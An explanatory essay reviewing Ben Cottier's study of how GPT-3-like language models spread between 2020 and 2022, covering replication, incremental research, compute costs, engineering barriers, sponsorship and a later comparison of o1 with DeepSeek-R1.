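# Ben Cottier's "Drivers of large language model diffusion" and how GPT-3's capabilities spread

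## The study and its first finding: most developers matched GPT-3 by varying it

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that predicts how a text will continue. The American company OpenAI published a paper about it in May 2020. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do three-digit arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its input, with no further training. OpenAI let customers use it through an online interface but did not release the model itself. Over the next two years, other companies and research groups trained similar models, and Meta offered copies of its own to outside researchers.

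Ben Cottier studied how this came about while a fellow at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The results appeared on 21 December 2022 as a series on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and the fifth post covers what drove the spread. Cottier calls the spread diffusion, meaning that someone acquires an artifact, or product, of AI research that another party had first. An artifact may be a trained model, code, a dataset or an insight about methods. Acquiring a different model that does roughly the same job also counts as diffusion, and much of the series relies on this loose definition.

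Cottier was mainly interested in future AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. If such AI spreads easily, more developers stay close to the leader, and Cottier expected closer competition to make them less careful. GPT-3 was a useful case to study because interest in reproducing it was unusually high and OpenAI had not released it.

### How Cottier worked

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Rethink Priorities' summary of the series, Cottier reports that the research took roughly 500 hours, mostly between April and August 2022. About 30 experts helped in interviews or by email, including about 17 with experience developing large language models and about 13 who worked on AI governance. The study mostly leaves out evidence that appeared from September 2022 onwards.

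Cottier's paper centers on nine case studies. He found them by filtering a public database of machine-learning systems for large language models, then adding others that experts mentioned. GPT-3 is one of the nine. Two more are attempts to match it that fell short: PanGu-alpha, from a Chinese collaboration that included Huawei, and GPT-NeoX-20B, from the independent research collective EleutherAI.

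Most of the people who built the nine models gave Cottier no useful information, although developers of GPT-NeoX-20B, Gopher and BLOOM did. Many figures are therefore estimates with a 90% confidence interval (90% CI), the range that Cottier thought was 90% likely to contain the true value. Some of these ranges span a factor of ten, and some are just the range Cottier would have been willing to bet on. Cottier warns on the front sheet of the project's database that the database is incomplete and that its sources are not always the most reliable ones available.

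This was also Cottier's first major project in AI governance. A manager at Rethink Priorities reviewed the whole series, but was not an expert in the topic and did not vet the reasoning thoroughly. Cottier reports medium to high confidence in the account of what happened between 2020 and 2022, and low to medium confidence in the forecasts and policy lessons. Asked how much the conclusions depended on the choice of GPT-3, Cottier guessed that if the cases did not generalise at all, the probabilities for the broader claims would change by 20 percentage points on average.

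The method is also biased towards what developers write about in public, so it could miss theft. Cottier found no case of anyone stealing or leaking a GPT-3-like model, and was 80% confident that the publicly visible routes were the most common and most important.

### What counts as a GPT-3-like model

Training a language model adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's predictions. Anyone with the weights can run or modify the model without the developer's involvement. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes, more than four times the memory of the best AI chip on the market in 2022.

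Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into this learning, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Researchers commonly estimate it as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model reads in training. GPT-3 read 300 billion tokens, so its estimated training compute is about 3E+23 FLOP, a 3 followed by 23 zeros.

Cottier calls a model GPT-3-like if it meets four conditions:

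- It learned to predict text one token after another.
- It is dense, meaning that the whole network takes part in every prediction. Some other designs use only certain sections at a time.
- Its training took at least 1E+23 FLOP.
- It read enough data to follow, roughly, the known scaling laws, which are measured regularities linking a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its compute.

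Cottier uses the compute threshold as a proxy for capability, partly because capability is hard to compare directly. Developers report results on different tests, and the same test can't be used for Chinese-language and English-language models. Compute is easier to estimate from a few published facts, and developers have good reason not to waste it.

Still, it is an imperfect proxy, since two developers can get very different results from the same compute. DeepMind, Google's sister company at the time, trained its model Chinchilla with as much compute as its earlier model Gopher, and Chinchilla performed significantly better. The scaling law that DeepMind published with Chinchilla in March 2022 gives the expected error L for a model with N weights and D tokens:

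L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

GPT-3's numbers yield an error of about 2.0025. Cottier then looked for the cheapest way to reach the same error and arrived at 15 billion weights and about 1.17 trillion tokens. That takes 1.05E+23 FLOP, a third of what OpenAI used and barely above the threshold. With slightly better methods, a developer could equal GPT-3 and drop out of the definition altogether. (Equal error does not guarantee equal performance on particular tasks, as Cottier notes.)

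The threshold also includes at least one model that Cottier does not count as GPT-3-like. Google's Meena passed 1E+23 FLOP earlier in 2020 than GPT-3 did, according to *Tracking large scale AI models*, a survey by Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI. Size alone would have been a worse measure. PanGu-alpha has 207 billion weights, more than GPT-3, but it was trained on only about 40 billion tokens, and Cottier was 90% confident that it was clearly less capable than GPT-3.

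### Four routes to a similar model

In open publication, a developer makes an artifact publicly available, or permits someone else to. Replication means intentionally copying an existing model by training one from scratch with the same architecture and coming within two percentage points of its results on shared benchmarks. Incremental research makes a small change to an existing method and produces something comparable or better. In multiple discovery, two parties reach the same result independently.

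Meta built OPT-175B as a deliberate reproduction of GPT-3, with the same number of weights. In May 2022 it made those weights available to researchers on application. The model therefore involved two routes of diffusion, first replication and then open publication.

The other developers changed something about GPT-3's approach. DeepMind made Gopher larger, with 280 billion weights, and Google made PaLM larger still, with 540 billion. The Israeli startup AI21 Labs kept Jurassic-1-Jumbo close to GPT-3's size but gave it a richer vocabulary by using a different tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. With Chinchilla, DeepMind balanced model size and the amount of data better. Cottier classifies all four models as incremental research.

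Gopher is hard to categorize. DeepMind had begun to scale up its language models before OpenAI published GPT-3. That looks like the start of a multiple discovery, but Cottier judged that multiple discovery played no significant part. His judgment depends on how much GPT-3's publication influenced OpenAI's rivals.

Cottier guesses that companies able to copy GPT-3 had three incentives to vary it instead. A changed model may do better on the tasks GPT-3 already handled. It may also serve other tasks or languages. And it looks newer, which attracts attention and improves the odds that a conference or journal accepts the paper. The cases fit these incentives. DeepMind could report that Gopher beat the previous best result on 100 tasks, 81% of those it compared. Naver in South Korea and Inspur and Baidu in China built models for Korean and Chinese, for which a copy of an English model would have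 been little use.

Cottier counts incremental research as diffusion, even though Google could train PaLM without receiving any artifact from OpenAI. He reasons that a developer who can build a larger or altered GPT-3 could probably have built a plain copy, so the altered models show who has the ability. Copies are also so expensive that there are too few to study. This approach works well for finding out who could build such a model by a given date, but less well for finding out what spread from OpenAI, because a company that already had the skill and the money may have needed little more than the news that the method worked.

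### The models in order

By September 2022 Cottier had found 13 models that met the definition. The dates below are mostly Cottier's estimates of when training ended.

| Model | Developer | Training complete | Main difference from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | before May 2020 | |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | 280 billion weights |
| HyperClova | Naver | about May 2021 | Korean, 204 billion weights |
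| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | about June 2021 | different tokenizer |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | about July 2021 | 530 billion weights |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | about July 2021 | Chinese, 245 billion weights |
| LaMDA-PT | Google | before September 2021 | 137 billion weights |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | about September 2021 | Chinese, 260 billion weights |
| PaLM | Google | about November 2021 | 540 billion weights |
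| Chinchilla | DeepMind | by March 2022 | better balance of size and data |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | none intended |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an open collaboration | July 2022 | not a copy; anyone can download the weights |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and partners | by August 2022 | Chinese and English, 130 billion weights |

Two intervals from this timeline became headline results. It took seven months to produce a better model than GPT-3 (DeepMind's Gopher) and 23 months to produce a successful copy (Meta's OPT-175B). The first interval ends when Gopher finished training, but the second ends when Meta published OPT-175B. DeepMind didn't announce Gopher until December 2021, 19 months after GPT-3, and OPT-175B finished training after about 20 months.

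The study has nine case studies and also counts nine GPT-3-like models that other developers produced before OPT-175B, listed in the table from Gopher to Chinchilla. The two groups are different. In a note to his fifth post, Cottier puts the overlap at seven models, but it can be at most four, because five of the case studies (GPT-3, PanGu-alpha, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM) are not among the nine predecessors. He seems to have confused the overlap with the number of case studies that meet the definition of GPT-3-like, which is seven according to Rethink Priorities' summary.

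The slip matters a little because the finding that incremental research prevailed rests on all nine predecessors, and Cottier looked at more than half of them only in a lighter survey.

### Did open publication overtake incremental research?

The nine GPT-3-like models developed before Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022 all came from incremental research, and none of their developers made the weights widely accessible. Cottier concluded that, with Meta's release, open publication had become the main way to get the weights of such a model.

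Cottier reached this conclusion by comparing numbers of people. Meta asked applicants for at least one research publication broadly relevant to the model. Cottier estimated that 1,000 people could qualify (90% CI: 200 to 3,000) and that Meta could grant all of them access within a year. The core teams that had built GPT-3-like models from scratch totaled 73 people, counting only models for which he had a team-size estimate. He did not know how many applications Meta had approved by November 2022, but was more than 80% confident that the number exceeded 73.

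That seems a reasonable assumption. If 1,000 people qualified, Meta had to approve only one in 13 of them for this to be true, or a little over a third at the low end of the range. However, the 73 is an undercount because it omits some of the models, as well as employees who could use their company's weights but weren't on the team that trained the model.

The answer is different for leading developers alone. Cottier names Google, DeepMind and OpenAI as the top three. OpenAI had GPT-3 from the start, DeepMind built Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google built PaLM. Incremental research was therefore still the more common route in this group after May 2022, since two developers had used it and neither needed Meta's weights to have a model of this class.

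Both counts are legitimate, but they address different concerns. Counting people makes sense for someone worried about misuse, because anyone with the weights can run the model. For the competition to build stronger systems, how the strongest developers got their models matters more. In Rethink Priorities' summary, Cottier calls diffusion among the top developers more important to understand, so the number of people is an odd basis for naming the prevailing route.

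### The copy that fell short

OPT-175B barely qualified as a replication. On the 14 benchmarks with results for both models, its accuracy was about 2% below GPT-3's on average, right at Cottier's limit. Cottier called the limit somewhat arbitrary and set it partly because Meta's own paper described the two models as comparable.

Readers objected that OPT-175B was much weaker than GPT-3 in use. Cottier agreed in a comment, writing that OPT-175B probably would not have counted as a successful replication if the project were starting afresh with a reconsidered definition of success. The report had been more or less finished for a few months, and Cottier had missed new evidence in that time. On 23 January 2023, Cottier added a note to the forum summary, writing that OPT-175B and BLOOM are both very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall, and that the rest of the report would stay unchanged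 for lack of time.

Cottier checked Meta's paper and thought that improvements to GPT-3 since 2020 were an unlikely explanation. The version behind OpenAI's interface in 2022 differed from the 2020 model, but as far as Cottier could tell, Meta had used OpenAI's original 2020 figures for these benchmarks where they existed, with the newer version as a cross-check or fallback. OPT-175B therefore passed Cottier's test, but a small average gap on 14 benchmarks is weak evidence that two models are equally useful.

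Without OPT-175B, the figure of 23 months to replicate GPT-3 no longer holds. EleutherAI, the only other group known to have attempted an explicit copy, had not produced one. Cottier's survey of models ran to 1 September 2022, 27 months after GPT-3's paper, and contains no other candidate. The result should then be "more than 27 months", with no upper bound.

The 23 months was also the time until someone made the weights of a model as good as GPT-3 available, and that figure changes much less, to about 26 months, with GLM-130B in place of OPT-175B. Tsinghua University announced GLM-130B in August 2022, and its developers reported better accuracy than GPT-3's on three benchmarks, by one, four and nine percentage points. Cottier suspected some cherry-picking and had spent only about two hours on the model, but he still thought it was probably better than GPT-3. As of October 2022, researchers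 had to apply for the weights, as with OPT-175B.

The correction makes incremental research look better in the comparison of routes. The models that Cottier rated above GPT-3 with some confidence, including Gopher, Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM, all came from developers who changed the recipe. The model that up to 1,000 researchers could request in May 2022 matched GPT-3 in size but not in quality, although it is still GPT-3-like under a definition that measures compute. Changing the recipe didn't guarantee a model as good as GPT-3, however. Cottier thought LaMDA-PT was probably worse, and gave HyperClova a 50% chance of being at least as powerful.

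## Publicity, and how much sooner rivals moved because of GPT-3

Google had the money and hardware to train a model of GPT-3's size before OpenAI did. Cottier thinks OpenAI did it first mainly because it was willing to spend more on a single model. If so, news of GPT-3's results could have been enough to prompt other companies to start similar projects, even without access to its weights or training code.

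Cottier ranks publicity first among the factors that sped up the spread of GPT-3-like models, ahead of sponsored computing power and open-source training software. He calls it hype, by which he means both the attention a result gets and the belief that it is promising, for instance that it is worth copying or opens up a good direction for research.

### How GPT-3 became famous

Much of the evidence comes from Toby Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a 2022 Oxford doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with OpenAI staff. One of them, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, described an effort to keep GPT-3 quiet. OpenAI held the paper back for some months, then released what Cameron called a "really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis. The paper didn't prominently feature examples of GPT-3's writing, which were the easiest way to see what the model could do. OpenAI had published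 a blog post about GPT-2, but it didn't publish one about the GPT-3 paper and left the authors to announce it on Twitter.

GPT-3 attracted little public interest at first. Cottier found that Google searches for "GPT-3" stayed at 1 to 2% of their 2020 peak from 28 May, when the paper came out, until 11 July. OpenAI had opened its online interface to a first group of users in June, and in mid-July some of them began to post demonstrations. Searches jumped to 36% of the peak, then reached it in the week of 19 to 25 July.

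Shevlane found the same pattern in about 63,000 tweets from 12 to 22 July. Tweets about GPT-3 rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours, not counting retweets, although Shevlane could not tell whether Twitter had supplied all of them. The most popular tweets showed GPT-3 writing working code. OpenAI's researchers had wanted little attention, but the interface was a commercial product and needed customers.

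The people who set research budgets at DeepMind and Google could read the GPT-3 paper in May, before the excitement on Twitter in July. Connor Leahy, a leading member of EleutherAI, told Shevlane that 99.9% of the damage was done when OpenAI published the paper. He thought the dangerous part was the evidence that larger models keep getting better, and he compared it to the atomic bomb, saying the bomb's only secret was that it was possible. If he is right, that excitement made little difference to the leading developers.

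### Did GPT-3 come early?

GPT-3 could speed up rivals only if they weren't already expecting something like it. Cottier therefore combined three estimates of when experts would have expected a model with GPT-3's training compute, based on the trends just before its publication.

For the first, he extended five trend lines from Epoch AI's data on training compute until they reached 3E+23 FLOP.

| Trend line | Date reached | Months after May 2020 | Weight |
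|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, whole deep-learning era | October 2021 | 17 | 0.4 |
| Language models, recent large-scale era | February 2021 | 9 | 0.2 |
| All models, recent large-scale era | October 2026 | 75 | 0.1 |
| All models, whole deep-learning era | February 2023 | 33 | 0.2 |
| Unusually large models only | March 2022 | 22 | 0.1 |

The weighted average is about 25 months. (October 2026 is actually 77 months after May 2020, but the error is too small to matter.) Cottier thought this estimate was too late, because most of the trend lines describe an average system, while GPT-3 was among the most expensive.

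The second estimate corrects for this. Language models that used about ten times the trend's compute were common. Google's Meena, for example, used 1.1E+23 FLOP in January 2020, when the trend stood at about 1E+22. Cottier therefore looked for the date when the language trend reached a tenth of GPT-3's compute, which was late July 2020, two months after GPT-3's paper came out.

The third estimate is the opinion of a researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety lab and whom Cottier does not name. This researcher thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other labs towards scaling about a year earlier than they would otherwise have gone. Cottier gave the three estimates weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2:

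0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

Cottier's 90% CI was 5 to 17 months. The post gives the upper end as October 2022, but 17 months after May 2020 is October 2021, so the year is probably a typo.

About 7.5 of the 11 months come from the first estimate, which Cottier trusted less than the second. Dropping the 75-month outlier lowers the first estimate to about 19 months and the total to about 9. On compute alone, GPT-3 may not have been very early. If the compute used for the largest language models had grown from Meena's level at the rate of the language trend, about sixfold a year, it would have reached GPT-3's level around the end of August 2020, only three months after GPT-3's paper.

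The confidence interval is also too narrow. Cottier took the standard deviation of the trend readings, 10 months, and used it as the 90% margin on each of the three estimates. He left the 75-month reading out of this step, though he kept it in the average. In a bell-shaped distribution, one standard deviation either side of the mean covers only about 68% of cases, so a 90% margin would be about 16 months.

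Combining the estimates shrank the margin from 10 months to 6 because the calculation treats their errors as independent. With a margin of 16 months instead of 10, the same calculation gives a range of about 1 to 21 months. The first two estimates also use the same data, so their errors are probably correlated, and Cottier acknowledges that this should widen the range. If those two errors are perfectly correlated, the range includes the possibility that GPT-3 arrived on schedule (zero months).

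### From 11 months to six

Cottier also estimated how much GPT-3 sped up work on larger language models at DeepMind and Google. His best guess was six months (90% CI: 1 to 18 months). He started from the 11-month figure and adjusted it by judgment after hearing from three people.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind and the last author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" to scale up. The unnamed researcher said that several groups were already training larger models every few months, with better results each time, but that not everyone saw scale as the main ingredient. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked with language models, didn't think GPT-3 had surprised researchers at the cutting edge, but called it impressive as engineering.

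Cottier went below 11 months partly because of Turc's answer and partly because compute trends don't fully capture the growing interest in such models since 2018, when OpenAI published the first GPT and Google published its language model BERT. He widened the range because he knew almost nothing about either company's plans in 2020.

Cottier uses the unnamed researcher's opinion twice, in the 11-month figure and as evidence for the speed-up. He points out the overlap, which matters little because the figure would still be between 10 and 11 months without that opinion.

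Turc's answer may also be weaker evidence against a speed-up than it looks. Turc also told Cottier that Google clearly had the resources to reach GPT-3's scale before OpenAI, but that it was unclear whether Google would have made this a priority. A result that doesn't surprise engineers can still give their managers a good reason to spend several million dollars. Irving's remark about an organisational push is consistent with this.

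GPT-3 therefore probably sped up its rivals, or at least DeepMind. The size of the effect is much less certain, and so is its cause. Rivals could have heard about GPT-3 before publication, read the paper in May or noticed the excitement in July. Cottier could not tell which of these mattered, and Irving did not make clear which he meant. Two developers at leading labs agreed, in informal conversations with Cottier, that information sometimes leaks between labs.

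This weakens the case for ranking publicity first. The six-month estimate covers the effect of learning about GPT-3 by any route, while much of Cottier's evidence for hype concerns the surge in July. If the news had already leaked, a quieter release would have changed little. If the paper was what made rivals move sooner, OpenAI would have had to withhold the results to prevent it, because experts would have read even a dull paper. The ranking is plausible if "publicity" means the knowledge that GPT-3 worked, but it is a guess if the word means public excitement.

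### Would someone else have got there anyway?

GPT-3's publication mattered less if a multiple discovery was already under way. Cottier found some evidence that it was.

DeepMind started early on larger models, soon after Irving joined from OpenAI in October 2019, to do research on making AI systems safe. OpenAI was also nervous that a competitor might publish first, and Cameron described to Shevlane the strain of holding back the GPT-3 paper.

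OpenAI had also published a paper on scaling laws in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper. It implied that a much larger version of GPT-2 would be predictably better. Cottier thought a developer with a model of GPT-2's size might just have had time to act on this, with two months to prepare, one to train, and one to evaluate and publish. But he considered one month too short for the last step, because Meta later took 78 days to build OPT-175B and another four months to publish it. In any case, a developer that scaled up because of the scaling laws paper would not have made the discovery independently.

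Cottier found the evidence against multiple discovery stronger. GPT-3 seemed to have come early, and Irving's remark suggests that DeepMind would have moved more slowly without it. Nobody announced another GPT-3-like model until Naver presented HyperClova a year later, and then many appeared. A year is more than enough to build one, so these projects probably began after GPT-3's paper.

Announcement dates are weak evidence, though, because developers can keep finished models secret, as DeepMind did with Gopher for about a year. Cottier considered whether a rival had a similar result in mid-2020 and held it back to improve on it. He thought this less than 50% likely because he would have expected the improved version within six months and none came out, but DeepMind waited longer than that to announce Gopher.

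Cottier estimated that without the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers, another developer would have needed six months (90% CI: 1 to 18 months) to discover a model with roughly GPT-3's capabilities. He took this figure directly from his estimate of the speed-up, but the two are different quantities, and for DeepMind they can't both be six months.

Gopher finished training in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3's paper and with whatever push that paper gave. DeepMind's own account, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), dates the training dataset to November 2020, which fits. If GPT-3 saved DeepMind s months, then without GPT-3 Gopher would have taken

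7 + s months, counted from May 2020.

A speed-up of six months gives a total of 13 months, or June 2021. For the total to be six months, the speed-up would have to be minus one month, meaning that GPT-3's publication had slowed DeepMind down. Gopher's greater size does not explain the gap. It used about twice GPT-3's compute, but the training run took only 920 hours, so stopping halfway would have saved less than three weeks.

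Another company could have reached GPT-3's level by November 2020, but there is no good candidate. Google seems to have finished its own GPT-3-like models, LaMDA-PT and PaLM, in 2021, even though it had GPT-3 as an example.

Thirteen months is within Cottier's range, so only his central figure needs to change. The correction helps his argument, because a longer wait makes multiple discovery less likely. It also supports his suspicion that OpenAI may have published earlier than necessary to be first. He wasn't confident about this, but he wanted developers to check more carefully whether they are in a race to publish.

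### A later test: o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI published both GPT-3's results and a long paper about them, so it is hard to tell how much sooner rivals would have moved if they had seen only the results. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI announced a model but kept most of the method secret.

The model, o1, writes out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before it answers. OpenAI disclosed in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published on 12 September 2024, that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training reinforces what earns a reward. It also showed that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more training and with more time to think. The announcement did not describe the algorithm, the training data or the rewards.

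OpenAI published a few sample chains of thought from o1 but hid the rest from users, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison took this to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train models on o1's reasoning.

In January 2025, four months after the announcement, the Chinese company DeepSeek presented a similar model, DeepSeek-R1, and explained how it worked. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with a version called R1-Zero, to which they gave no examples of how to reason. For each training question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded each answer for following the required format and for being correct. Training then compared each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

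advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage became more likely, and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and correct answers earn 1 and the rest 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. R1-Zero learned to write longer chains of thought, check its work and try other approaches. Its score on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

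The final model, R1, had further training to make its reasoning more readable and to improve it at other tasks. It performed about as well as o1 had in OpenAI's announcement:

| Test | o1 (OpenAI) | DeepSeek-R1 (Guo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Codeforces rating, programming | 1,673 | 2,029 |

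Each company ran its own tests, so small differences mean little. The gap on AIME is less than one question on a 15-question paper.

DeepSeek's R1 supports Leahy's view that knowing a result is possible can matter more than knowing how it was achieved. DeepSeek published R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1 with few details, while DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after a detailed paper on GPT-3 came out. But DeepSeek had a smaller task, because it could add reinforcement learning to V3, a strong language model that it released in December 2024, whereas DeepMind had to train Gopher from scratch. DeepSeek's researchers had also devised their training algorithm before o1 appeared.

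Anyone who read OpenAI's announcement also knew to try reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and that more of it would probably help. DeepSeek may also have had unintended help from OpenAI's earlier models. Guo and colleagues write that V3's training data included web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models, though they had not added such material on purpose.

If DeepSeek was already working on reasoning models before September 2024, R1 may be partly a case of multiple discovery. The four-month gap between o1 and R1 therefore shows only that OpenAI could have delayed R1 by at most four months by withholding o1's method. How much o1's announcement sped up DeepSeek depends on when R1 would have appeared without the announcement, the same unknown that makes Cottier's six-month estimate so uncertain.

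## What held developers back, what helped them, and the diffusion cascade

Google and DeepMind could act on the news of GPT-3 because they already had the chips, data and engineers to train a similar model. In Rethink Priorities' summary, Cottier concludes that they had lacked only the insight into how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with size. For other developers, Cottier ranks the cost of compute as the largest barrier and the shortage of people who could train a model of that size as the second.

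### The cost of compute

Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 and for Meta's copy of it are as follows, with 90% CIs in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million (5 to 33) | $1.7 million (1.5 to 2.3) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million (15 to 130) | $6 million (4 to 10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The second row is mostly a guess. Cottier assumed that a whole project uses about three times as much compute as its final training run. He based this on one expert's opinion and his own intuition. EleutherAI used only one and a half times as much for GPT-NeoX-20B, but its team had already trained several smaller models.

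Meta's final run was about seven times cheaper, mainly because it had newer chips. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, which can do at most 125 trillion operations per second. Meta used the A100, which can do 312 trillion and cost about the same to rent in 2022. Meta also kept its chips busier, reaching 47% of their peak speed, against a reported 21% for GPT-3. Together these two differences explain most of the saving:

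(312 / 125) × (47 / 21) ≈ 5.6

Cottier left the second difference out of the study and added it later in a comment, where he called it the smaller factor. But at 2.2, it is nearly as large as the first, which is 2.5, and it depends partly on software and skill.

Cottier also estimated that compute for an average project cost 16 times as much as labour (90% CI: 3 to 81). He put compute at 87% of the two costs combined, which implies a ratio of only about seven. The higher figure is probably an average that a few extreme values pull up.

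Even a ratio of seven may be too high. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the full development costs of GPT-3, OPT-175B and the later GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the total, so hardware and energy cost 1 to 2.5 times as much as labour. Leaving out staff's company shares raises the ratio to between 2 and 4, which is still at the bottom of the 2022 range or below it.

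Part of the gap comes from how Cottier and colleagues counted hardware. They counted only the value each project's chips lost while in use, which came to $4 million for all of GPT-3's development. That method suits a company that will reuse its chips, but a newcomer has to rent chips, at about twice the cost on average, or buy them for 10 to 100 times as much. So compute could have been the larger barrier for newcomers, but the ratio of 16 is weak evidence of that.

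The case studies are better evidence. Every developer that succeeded could spend roughly $1 million to $10 million on compute. Collecting the raw text for a dataset like GPT-3's cost much less, about $660,000. PanGu-alpha is a less convincing example. Its developers trained it on too little text, but Cottier thought a lack of time, a lack of money and a technical problem were equally likely reasons.

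### The shortage of engineers

GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, generally fitted on a single chip, but anyone copying GPT-3 had to split it across many machines and keep them working together. Connor Leahy told Shevlane that copying GPT-2 had meant plugging parts together, but that he could not have copied GPT-3 alone.

Iulia Turc, the former Google engineer, told Cottier that designing a model is very different from scaling it up, and that companies have better engineers for scaling than universities do. The unnamed researcher from an AI safety lab thought the hardest part for academic groups was hiring engineers to write the training code, work that does little for a doctoral student's career. This researcher also warned that the first attempt at training would probably fail.

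Only labs with teams of ten or more produced GPT-3-like models, with the possible exception of BLOOM. Dozens of people worked on BLOOM's design but, according to its lead engineer, probably only three worked on engineering. Cottier estimated that a team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion weights or more.

Salaries understate this barrier because they cover only the cost of a team that has already been hired. Ten engineers at $150,000 a year cost $750,000 for a six-month project. If they insist on one- or two-year contracts, the cost rises to $1.5 million or $3 million. Some employers can't attract these engineers with any salary they can offer, and Cottier suspects this is partly why no government lab built such a model in-house.

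Inexperience also makes compute more expensive. Cottier used a simple formula for the compute budget:

budget = K × D × P / U

P is the list price of the final training run on rented chips working at peak speed, about $816,000 for a model like GPT-3 on A100s. K is the project's total compute divided by that of the final run, D is the fraction of the list price that the developer pays, and U is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. Cottier's example of a leading lab has K = 2, D = 0.3 and U = 0.5, which gives a project compute cost of about $1 million. His example of a less experienced team has K = 5, D = 0.63 and U = 0.3, which gives about $8.6 million.

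Owning chips instead of renting them explains a factor of about two in that roughly ninefold difference. The remaining factor of four comes from making fewer mistakes and using the chips better. The inputs are illustrative, but they show that the two barriers are hard to rank separately, because a team with enough money can make up for inexperience.

### Sponsors, and why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion

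Groups without millions of dollars needed someone else to supply the compute. Cottier ranks this sponsorship second among the things that sped up diffusion, after publicity.

EleutherAI first used a Google programme that gave researchers free access to the company's own AI chips. Leahy told Shevlane that Google could not spare enough for a model of GPT-3's size, and by December 2020 the group was ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin-mining company moving into cloud computing, offered a deal. EleutherAI would test its hardware and work out what customers needed to train large models, and CoreWeave would buy the chips and let the group train a model on them for free.

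Two French public research agencies, CNRS and GENCI, provided €3 million to train BLOOM on Jean Zay, a national supercomputer. Hugging Face, an American AI company, led much of the development.

Cottier thinks sponsorship in the West has only helped smaller groups catch up to where the leading labs were in 2020. Sponsorship can still give many more people access to a model, as when BigScience let anyone download BLOOM. Jack Clark, a former head of policy at OpenAI, objected in March 2021 that Google was helping others release such models while avoiding responsibility for the decision.

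Even with a sponsor, EleutherAI stopped at GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion weights, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. Cottier blames a lack of chips. Leahy said the same in April 2021, when a global shortage was holding up hundreds of chips that CoreWeave had ordered. cfoster0, a LessWrong user who took part in EleutherAI, instead said that many members did not want to speed up the race to build more powerful AI.

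Both can be true of a loose group of volunteers. Some members clearly wanted a larger model, since one wrote on Twitter that they had asked Google for enough chips to reach 100 billion weights. Reluctance therefore doesn't explain the delays of 2020 and 2021, but it may help explain why the group stopped after training the smaller model.

It is also uncertain whether more chips would have been enough. Sid Black, the main contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B, put the chance that the team had the necessary skills at 40 to 50%. In the fifth post, Cottier called this overconfident and said only that, given enough compute, success by February 2022 was more than 20% likely. In an earlier post he had been 65% confident of much the same thing. So EleutherAI is a less clear example of compute holding a developer back than Cottier's account suggests.

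### What a diffusion cascade is

Cottier ranks open-source software for training large models third among the factors that accelerated diffusion, and it is the main part of what he calls a diffusion cascade. He defines this as diffusion speeding up when artifacts relevant to producing a closed model spread. At first, only one developer has access to the model, and every other developer lacks some of the knowledge or resources needed to produce it. Others then publish tools, data and findings that fill these gaps, until more developers can build something similar.

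Cottier names four kinds of artifact that drive a cascade and scores each from 1 to 5, using his own judgment, for how much it had sped up diffusion by the time he wrote.

**Open-source training tools (5).** These programs contain much of the engineering knowledge that a new team lacks. The main ones were Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed. Black found the two tools frustrating and slow to adapt, but was glad to have them and called Megatron-LM "really fast".

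**Details in research papers (4).** A developer that keeps a model closed may still describe how it trained the model. The developers of all nine models in the case studies published the architecture and the main training settings. Each paper might leave something out, but a reader could combine details from several papers.

**Smaller open models (3).** Developers can learn from GPT-2 and the smaller versions of OPT exactly how to implement a design that a paper only describes. This saves less work than one might expect, because papers already give most of the design and developers still have to train the larger model from scratch.

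**Open datasets (3).** EleutherAI assembled the Pile, a large text dataset, without any funding. Removing duplicates alone took several days. Meta later used part of the Pile to train OPT-175B.

### From Megatron to OPT-175B

The best example of a cascade begins with GPT-2. *Megatron-LM* (2019) describes how Nvidia's researchers used 512 chips to train a similar model with 8.3 billion weights, more than five times as many as GPT-2. They split the calculations within each layer among several chips, a method now known as tensor parallelism, and published the code.

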